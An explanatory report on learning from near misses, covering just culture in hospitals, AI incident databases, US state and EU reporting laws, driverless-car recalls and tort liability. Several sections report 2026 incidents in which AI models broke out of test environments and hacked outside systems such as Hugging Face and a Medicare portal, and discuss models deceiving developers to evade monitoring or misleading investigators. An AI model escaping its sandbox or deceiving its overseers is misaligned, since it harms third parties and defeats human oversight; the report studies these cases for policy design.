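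Hospitals seem to adopt the name "just culture" more easily than the practice. In a 2007 survey, 70% of responding hospitals in Pennsylvania said they had introduced just culture at least partly. Barger and colleagues later worked with ten volunteer hospitals, where patient safety officers checked policies, investigations and disciplinary records. Only three of the ten reported that discipline consistently depended on employees' choices regardless of harm, and only one had policies that defined the three kinds of behaviour. The hospitals scored a combined 62 out of a possible 220 points. Ten hospitals can't represent all hospitals, but these had volunteered, so they were probably more committed to the approach than most.

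There is little sign that adopting just culture makes staff feel safer from punishment for errors. *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) analysed a survey of 270 US hospitals, most of which said they had adopted it, together with data on quality and safety culture. It found no improvement in whether staff thought their hospital responded to errors without punishing them. Self-reporting was among the top three sources of cases for review in only 25 of the hospitals, according to the blog Skeptical Scalpel. But adoption was associated with more effective reviews by clinical colleagues, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*.

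These results count more against announcing a just culture than against practising one. If hospitals say they ignore harm but still punish staff for it, surveying them cannot show what would happen if they stopped.

### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

An organisation can also keep reviewers from overreacting to the outcome by withholding it until they have rated the conduct. The insolvency professionals who did not know how the rescue plan ended gave it more moderate ratings than those who did.

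It is harder to hide the outcome in a real case file than in a short written story. The file may contain an ambulance record or a lawyer's letter, and its length alone can suggest that something terrible happened. Someone outside the review team therefore has to prepare the file by removing everything that came after the decision under review.

If an organisation reviews only harmful cases, reviewers know that harm occurred even when every mention of the outcome has been removed from the file. They can be unsure of the outcome only if they also receive files about harmless errors and files in which nobody made an error. Choosing some cases at random would achieve this and give harmless errors a better chance of being investigated.

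Reviewers must also seal their first rating so that they can't change it unnoticed, since just asking for an estimate in advance did little good in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments. They should still see the outcome later, in case it is evidence of something they missed. They can then add a second rating and state what new evidence justifies the change.

### What small accidents can teach

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many people who ran safety programmes inferred that preventing small accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

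Medicine also has far more harmless events than serious ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This is a good reason to study near misses, because reviewers who wait for serious harm will have few cases to learn from.

Heinrich's ratio of small to large accidents does not show that they have the same causes. Safety researchers have objected to his reasoning because minor and fatal accidents often have different ones. Suppose the robots in a warehouse have 300 harmless bumps a year. Worn wheels cause 290, and the other ten happen because the robots fail to detect people who are crouching. New wheels would prevent about 97% of the bumps, but the robots would be just as likely to crush someone.

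The objection limits what reviewers can learn from a total, but they can still learn from a near miss that has the same cause as a possible disaster. Both crews near Dulles misunderstood the same clearance, but only the second hit the mountain. Reviewers should therefore sort near misses by cause and consider how bad the result of each cause could have been. In the warehouse, the ten failures to detect a person deserve more attention than the 290 other bumps.

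### What AI incident databases collect

Wei and Heim describe three main public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Members of the public submit cases to all three, and editors decide which to publish. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents.

These methods favour events that somebody noticed and thought worth publicising. If a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose and the user ignores the advice, the error will rarely make the news. Hoffmann points out that gradual harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, seldom appear as separate incidents.

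The number of entries is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database gained 279 entries between the start of 2025 and Hoffmann's report that October, but one entry can combine several related events. A rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used it or that journalists took more interest. The database is a good source of examples of what can go wrong, but a poor guide to how often failures happen.

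Wei and Heim note that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents, and have little support from industry and government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and outsiders rarely have access to a developer's logs or test results.

Developers do not find every incident on their own. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that AI incidents have no common reporting standards and that companies found some of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents only after a similar case at OpenAI became known.

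### Designing a reporting system for AI

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to see what might suit general-purpose AI. They suggest that governments and industry bodies let employees, users and outsiders report near misses, and that nobody should be punished for reporting their own.

They also advise against using one system for both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. One system could collect confidential reports for learning, and another could handle complaints and enforcement. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

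Companies also need their own reporting channels. In a European poll of consumers who reported a faulty product, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. An AI company that gives users no way to report errors will therefore miss many of them, even if the government has an excellent reporting system.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical information. Their products are used in many industries, and their employees have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting with those of other safeguards, so their suggestions are more about how to design a reporting system than whether to have one.

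AI developers that keep logs have an advantage over aviation in the 1970s, because they can sample the logs for errors instead of waiting for someone to admit one. This works less well for models that anyone can download and run, because their developers may never see how people use them. Investigators also can't safely rely on a model's own account of what it did. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it an incentive to mislead investigators.

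### A form to complete before learning the outcome

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together when they are not. A clerk removes from the case file any record of what happened after the answer, and adds the file to a batch that includes randomly chosen cases. The reviewers then fill in this form.

| Question | Reviewers' answer |
|---|---|
| What did the system do, and what standard applied? | It called the combination safe. The pharmacy's reference guide lists it as dangerous, so this was an error. |
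| How often does this kind of error happen? | Pharmacists checked 500 of last month's 40,000 answers about drug combinations and found three such errors. That suggests about 240 a month. |
| What could have happened next? | The customer might have checked with a pharmacist, or taken both drugs and suffered serious bleeding. We estimate a 1 in 4 chance of taking both, and then a 1 in 50 chance of serious bleeding. |
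| How much harm should we expect? | 240 × 1/4 × 1/50 = 1.2 cases of serious bleeding a month. |
| What did the people responsible know and do? | The product team knew that the chatbot often missed dangers when customers used brand names. It delayed the fix by six weeks because it believed customers would check with a pharmacist. |
| How do we rate their conduct? | At-risk behaviour. They wrongly believed the risk was justified. |
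| What should change, if anything? | Pharmacists should answer questions about brand-name drugs until the team fixes the fault. |
| What could the outcome teach us? | It could change our estimates of the danger. It should change our rating of the team only if it reveals something new about what they knew or did. |

The reviewers sign and date the form before they open the rest of the file. They also order a larger sample, because three errors in 500 answers are compatible with about 50 to 700 errors a month. If the file shows that the customer suffered serious bleeding, the reviewers might reconsider the 1 in 50 estimate and record their reasons. Even if the customer never took the tablets, the chatbot is still giving about 240 dangerous answers a month, and pharmacists need to take over those questions.

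## Which AI failures trigger legal duties before anyone is hurt

A company that finds an alarming failure in its AI system that hasn't harmed anyone can fix it and tell nobody, unless a law requires a report. Whether the law requires one usually depends on how it defines an incident. Some definitions cover only failures that have killed someone or caused serious damage, while others also cover failures that create a serious risk.

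An incident in July 2026 shows why the wording matters. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models left the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that two models were involved and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. OpenAI published its own account and allowed an outside investigation. The intrusion did some harm, because Hugging Face had to deal with a breach, but nobody was injured. Regulators still had good reason to want to know about it, because models that can escape a test could do far more damage another time.

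### Three state laws with almost the same definition

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, and both take effect on January 1, 2027.

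| Event | Further condition | Does it require actual harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Someone dies or is injured | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm results | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Someone dies or is injured | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it | No |

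A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A hostile group that steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under California's SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. By then, a warning is much less useful. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added this condition.

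The second kind of incident has an even higher threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. On a literal reading, an unsupervised cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not qualify.

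Only the fourth kind can be a pure near miss, and it is defined narrowly. A model that breaks out of its environment without deceiving its developer does not qualify, however dangerous the breakout. The exception for tests would not automatically have excused OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability is not necessarily designed to provoke deception. But to qualify, the incident would still have had to involve both deception and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three laws.

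All three laws also require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it makes some reports faster without adding any near misses.

New York and Illinois also require a company to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. California requires a report only if the incident definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The "reasonable belief" standard lowers the certainty required for a report, but not the harm required. A company must therefore report before it has proof if it reasonably believes that a model it lost control of has injured someone, but it usually need not report an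 escape that it knows injured nobody.

New York first chose a wider definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a 2025 version in which a "safety incident" included certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included a model acting without a user's request, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face incident would probably have qualified as one.

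Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the definition with California's.

### Duties that do not depend on an incident

The same state laws focus much less on outcomes when they deal with how companies manage risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In Illinois, they will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

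A company can break these rules without hurting anyone, for example by failing to follow its own framework. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Two companies that skip the same promised test can therefore face the same penalty even if only one of their models later causes an accident.

This is process-based assessment, but it is only as good as the framework each company writes, and a company that promises little can comply easily. The duties also mainly produce plans and risk assessments, while incident reports would show whether the precautions worked. A regulator that receives a sound plan but never hears about the breakouts the plan failed to prevent may overestimate how safe the company is.

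### "Serious incidents" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

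The words "leads to" exclude most near misses. If a system suggests a fatal drug dose and a nurse corrects it, the error has not led to any of these results. The definition is still broader than the American one because it doesn't require an injury. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their sex, the breach can count even if no applicant can show they would otherwise have got the job.

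Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some systems used in hiring and medicine, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action.

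The reporting duty in Article 73 may not apply yet. The published article gives a start date of August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But the European Commission's proposal for the delay also covered the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. If those rules do not apply yet, Article 73 has no high-risk systems to cover, and in practice the reporting duty is delayed too.

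The delay also affects a duty that applies even when no one has been harmed. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the authorities. This duty could cover a dangerous fault found in a log before it hurts a patient. Article 20 is in the postponed chapter, so the EU has delayed one of its best tools for dealing with near misses.

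Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the delay does not affect. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models. Under a voluntary EU code of practice, these reports should include patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. Near misses therefore appear as background in a report on a serious incident, and a developer that has had only near misses has no such report to include them in.

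### Whether OpenAI had to report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a "serious incident" arguably would not cover it, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

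Fischer and Presta link this point to an article that states the opposite conclusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (the full title ends with "If We're Lucky"), Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If they are right, whether regulators hear about a breakout can depend on what the model happens to reach. A model that escapes but reaches nothing it can damage may reveal the same weakness in the developer's controls without creating any duty to report it.

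The Act may not cover models that are still in testing. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang considers this a structural gap, since an unreleased model can attack another company as effectively as a released one.

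Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office acted without waiting for this dispute to be settled. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

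Those are sensible questions about process, and the Commission could ask them without first proving serious harm, but it had to know about the incidents to ask them. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the breach. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

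### Proposals to include near misses

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI proposed seven changes to American and European reporting rules. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases even if they did no harm. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace actions to the AI agent that took them, and plan how to fix the failure. Regulators would check the fixes and share the lessons with other companies. The paper also recommends a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

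OpenAI has asked California for a narrower change to SB 53, a law it once opposed. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition says "could," a failed attempt might also count.

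OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face incident well but leaves out other warning signs. The new wording would not cover a model that switched off its developer's monitoring without touching another company's systems. It also would not cover the theft of a model's weights, because the model doesn't commit the theft. GovAI's approach is more likely to cover new kinds of failure as well as the kind that has already happened.

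The table shows how the different definitions would apply to the Hugging Face incident.

| Rule or proposal | Words that matter most | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | No, according to officials in California; the other two laws use the same words |
| EU AI Act | "Directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | Disputed |
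| New York's repealed 2025 definition | "Increased risk of critical harm" | Probably |
| OpenAI's proposal | Conduct that "could bypass" a third party's security | Almost certainly |
| GovAI's proposal | Near misses, including during evaluation | Almost certainly |

### Objections to reporting near misses

One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. If a developer's AI agents carried out ten million tasks a day and got around a restriction in one of every 100,000, that company alone would report 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be trivial, and a few important ones could get lost among them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires reports of some harmless malfunctions, receives more than two million medical device reports a year.

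The number of reports is a reason to sort near misses rather than ignore them. If one in 1,000 of the agents' cases could have caused serious harm, the developer would have to describe only about 37 a year individually. It could report the rest as a quarterly count, with the number of tasks. The FDA already accepts quarterly summaries of many device malfunctions.

Such a count would also fill a gap in the state laws. Their reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The forms do not have to include how often people used the model, so regulators could not calculate an error rate from them even if every developer reported every incident.

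Hochul's objection about vagueness is harder to answer. "Increased risk" has no obvious lower limit, since almost any malfunction tells engineers something new about what could go wrong. Cautious companies might report everything, while others might decide that nothing qualifies. Definitions based on harm can also be unclear, as the dispute over OpenAI's duty in Europe shows, but a death is usually easier to establish than a risk of death.

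Medical device rules show that lawmakers can write a workable test. The EU's Medical Device Regulation counts an incident as serious if it led to death or serious harm to health, or "might have led or might lead" to either. American manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. This requires a company to imagine the same failure under slightly different circumstances. An AI law could add examples, such as a model gaining access to an outside company's systems, so that developers don't have to guess about the most important cases.

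Reports could also reveal security weaknesses. An account of how a model escaped may help someone else's model escape, and a government database of such accounts would attract hackers. These risks justify keeping technical details secret until developers have fixed the fault, but they are a weaker reason not to tell the regulator at all. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and California's officials must consider cybersecurity before passing reports to other agencies.

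But secrecy limits what other developers can learn. California's first annual summary of incidents, due by January 1, 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. If no breakout meets the definition, the summary could include no compulsory reports of the failures that made headlines in 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort it.

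### Protecting companies that report

A company cannot report an incident it never discovers, so a reporting duty can discourage it from looking. Suppose one developer checks its logs every day and finds 50 near misses, while another checks once a year and finds two. If the regulator counts each report against the company, the careful developer is judged more harshly. GovAI's proposal to preserve specified data and OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring would both make it harder for companies to avoid reports by not looking.

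Fines alone may not be enough to make companies report incidents. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so if a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the state will discover an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000. A public scandal or the loss of a large customer could cost far more. The state laws keep reports out of public records, but a company that reports its own violation may still be penalized.

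GovAI's safe harbour would give companies a reason to report near misses, much as confidential reporting does for pilots. A sensible version might waive or reduce penalties when a company reports a near miss promptly and fully, then fixes the cause. It should not cover deliberate violations or false reports. Otherwise a company could knowingly take a large risk, report it the next day and treat the report as permission to continue.

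The protection should also end if the company keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it. By then the regulator is learning little from the reports, and the public is still at risk.

### Acting on a driverless car's errors

Vehicle regulators already act before anyone is hurt. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

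Waymo's low overall injury rate does not make the ban unreasonable. Most of the evidence for that rate comes from city streets, and a car that enters a freeway work zone could hit workers at high speed. The new errors also suggested that Waymo's June recall over construction zones had not fully worked. California restricted the cars only where the problem had appeared, which limited the disruption if the risk turned out to be small.

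American recall law does not require an injury either. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell federal regulators within five working days and then provide a remedy. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use. Whether the number is significant depends partly on the failure rate and on how important the part is to safety. This test comes close to judging a product by its error rate, weighted by how serious the errors are.

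Waymo's recall over stopped school buses fits this approach because the fault was passing the buses, whether or not a car hit a child. In November 2026, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had issued two more recalls, one before it had a fix. Such a recall still warns regulators and the public, and the company can limit where its cars drive until the fix is ready.

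In the summer of 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of cases in which driverless cars had got in the way of its crews. In August, a California commission still allowed the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers.

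Besides citing the injury, the department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to show officials the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed at the time. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal regulators. This part of the case against Cruise did not depend on bad luck, because misleading a regulator is wrong however badly the victim is hurt.

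The crash may have been partly bad luck. Cruise later estimated that its cars, before a software update, could have had a similar crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. They had driven about five million miles without a human driver. On those figures, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between about 5% and 39%. Cruise made the estimate after the crash and had a reason to want a low number, but even an accurate estimate would not show that the risk was acceptable.

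The fault would also have been hard to notice without the injury. Pulling over after a collision is normally good driving, but it became dangerous because the car failed to recognise that someone was underneath. If nobody had been under the car, a regulator counting traffic violations would probably have recorded nothing wrong. Officials can recognise at once that driving into a closed work zone is an error, so California could act against Waymo before a worker was hurt. To find a fault like Cruise's in time, someone would have had to test what the car did after hitting a person.

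## Whether liability should wait for harm

A regulator can restrict a driverless car before it hurts anyone, but a court can seldom award damages until somebody has suffered harm. In 2011 the American credit reporting company TransUnion was using software that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It wrongly flagged thousands of people whose names matched. When 8,185 of them sued together, the US Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that only 1,853 could claim damages in federal court for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to lenders or other businesses. The software had made the same error about the other 6,332, but TransUnion had not passed those alerts on.

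The claimants relied on a credit reporting statute. Tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, similarly requires harm.

### What a claimant has to prove

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, says it would be hard to prove that an AI developer was negligent, meaning that it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. The victim would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil says nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems safe. Courts also consider only a narrow range of choices. If a driver hits a pedestrian, they consider whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, they would be unlikely to call a developer negligent just for releasing a kind of system that nobody can fully control.

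Product liability requires a defect, and Weil describes three kinds in American law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own specifications, such as a copy of a model with the wrong weights. The seller is liable for this kind no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. Most serious AI cases would probably concern design, and courts would decide whether an alternative was reasonable by weighing costs and benefits, much as they do in negligence cases.

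American courts apply strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, to abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Weil argues that they could also apply it to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, but he thinks the courts are unlikely to do so without a better understanding of the risks.

| Rule | Must the maker have been careless? | Must the product have been defective? | Must someone have suffered harm? |
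|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product liability | Not formally, but the test for design defects is similar | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its medical chatbot then tells 10,000 patients to take the wrong dose. If every patient ignores the advice, the developer owes no damages, because ordinary damages compensate for a loss and no patient suffered one. If one patient follows the advice and loses a kidney, the developer may owe that patient the full cost of the injury, but it still owes nothing for the other 9,999 errors.

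### Two careless drivers

The legal philosopher Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, considers whether it is fair for liability to depend on whether carelessness happens to cause harm. In his story, two drivers called Fate and Fortune each glance at a shoe sale. Fortune drives on without incident. Fate does not notice that the traffic has slowed, and hits a motorcyclist called Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

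Fate's mistake was an ordinary one. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) cites a 1970 US government study that found that even a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

Compensation and punishment raise separate questions. Hurt needs the same medical care whether Fate was looking at shoes or having a heart attack, but Fate behaved no worse than Fortune. Waldron points out that compensating victims is central to tort law but at best secondary in criminal law. A country can also compensate victims without making the person who hurt them pay. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public scheme and barred most lawsuits over their injuries, leaving the police and regulators to deal with careless conduct.

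Schroeder (1990) argues in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* that people should be liable for the risks they create, whether or not harm follows. A driver controls how much risk he takes, but whether it leads to harm is a matter of chance. Suppose a glance at a shop window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury. Each driver who glanced would pay $50 into a fund, and 100,000 such payments would cover one victim. Equally careless drivers would pay the same amount, and nobody would go bankrupt because of a moment's inattention.

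In practice, somebody would have to detect every glance. That is hopeless for human drivers who make nine errors in five minutes, but less so for a company whose software logs what it does. The company would still need to know how likely each kind of error was to hurt someone.

Other philosophers think it is fair to hold people responsible for outcomes. Tony Honoré compared this responsibility to a series of bets. We take credit when our actions turn out well, partly through luck, so we should also accept responsibility when they turn out badly. Most competent people gain more than they lose over a lifetime. This argument is weak for Fate, who lost everything on one bet, but stronger for an AI company, which earns money from millions of uses that go well and can afford to pay for the few that don't.

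Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, accept that luck affects tort liability at several stages. A driver may be more or less skilled than average, may or may not hit someone, and may hit a person who is unusually easy to injure. They defend tort law by arguing that damages redress a wrong done to a particular victim rather than measure how badly the defendant behaved. Hurt has a claim against Fate, who wronged him by injuring him, but Fortune injured nobody and so owes nobody redress.

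This explains why Hurt can sue Fate and not Fortune, but not why Fate should face ruinous liability for a brief lapse. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) question the fairness of current tort law and of corrective justice, a theory that defends it as making wrongdoers repair the losses they cause. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument also leaves the state free to penalise Fortune, for example with a traffic fine, which doesn't require a victim because it isn't redress.

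Keating proposes moving liability from individuals to the organisations that carry out risky activities. A delivery firm can expect some of its drivers to hit someone each year, even if it can't predict which ones. If the firm pays for all such accidents, whether or not the driver was careless, it can spread the cost over its customers, and no driver faces ruin because of bad luck. This approach fits AI developers well, because many of the accidents their systems cause are a predictable result of running them on a large scale, even when nobody can predict the individual accident.

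### Paying for harm as a way of paying for risk

Economists defend liability for harm in another way. If a company knows that it will pay for every injury it causes, it has a reason to reduce the risk before anyone is injured. The economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets this out in a simple model. A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises:

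total cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Suppose a company is about to release a product that could cause $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and any harm. Its expected cost therefore equals society's total cost, so it will choose the precautions that minimize that total.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
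|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Basic test | $2,000 | 4 in 10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Extended test | $6,000 | 2 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

A firm that can pay for the harm will run the basic test without a regulator telling it to, even though it will probably never have an accident. Deterrence isn't weakened when a careless firm sometimes causes no harm and escapes liability, because the firm didn't know it would be lucky when it decided whether to run the test.

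In practice, luck also evens out for a large company. If its products cause an average of 100 independent injuries a year, the yearly number will usually be between 80 and 120, so its yearly liability bill is a fair guide to the risk it creates. A small firm that expects one injury in 1,000 releases may never pay anything, so liability gives it the right incentives only if its managers take a rare cost seriously.

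A negligence rule can lead to the same precautions. If courts treat the basic test as reasonable care, the firm will spend $2,000 on it to avoid liability. But it then pays nothing for the remaining $4,000 of expected harm, which affects whether it releases the product. If the release would earn $5,000 before the cost of testing, the firm gains $3,000, while society as a whole loses $1,000. Shavell therefore concludes that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity even when everyone takes proper care.

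### What strict liability leaves to chance

A court needs less information under strict liability. In a negligence case, it must decide what precautions were reasonable, what the defendant did and how much harm resulted. Under strict liability, it can skip the first two, so hindsight bias can't lead it to find a careful company negligent. Under negligence, the bias can also distort companies' behaviour before an accident. Shavell shows that when courts may misjudge care, companies tend to take more precautions than are worthwhile, to leave a margin for the court's mistakes.

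Strict liability still leaves some room for hindsight bias. Judges and juries must decide whether the product caused the injury, and the test for a design defect requires them to judge what was reasonable. A disaster may also change whether an activity looks abnormally dangerous.

Under strict liability, what a company pays still depends partly on luck. A careful company and a careless one pay the same if they cause the same harm, and neither pays if nobody is hurt. An award of damages is therefore a poor measure of how responsibly a company behaved, and regulators and journalists should not treat it as a finding of carelessness. On average, the rule makes companies pay for the risks they create, even if nobody can judge their individual decisions well.

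### When companies don't pay in full

The argument so far assumes that a company pays for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can't lose more than it has. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, or spend too little on safety.

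The same happens on a smaller scale with the product that could cause $10 million of harm. Without a test, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $10,000. If the firm has only $1 million in assets, it expects to pay $1,000 (1/1,000 × $1 million). The basic test would reduce that expected payment to $400 but costs $2,000, so the firm saves money by skipping it.

Negligence reduces this problem somewhat more than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the basic test lowers the firm's expected payments but doesn't eliminate them, so it is worth the money only to a firm with more than about $3.3 million in assets. Under negligence, running the test frees the firm from all liability, so a firm with more than $2 million in assets will run it. A firm with $1 million will skip the test under either rule.

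Companies may also escape paying because victims don't know what hurt them or decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability that a company has to pay. If only one in five victims of a faulty insurance algorithm successfully sues, each award should be five times the harm. This restores the right incentive, but it makes limited assets a bigger problem because the company needs five times as much money for each award.

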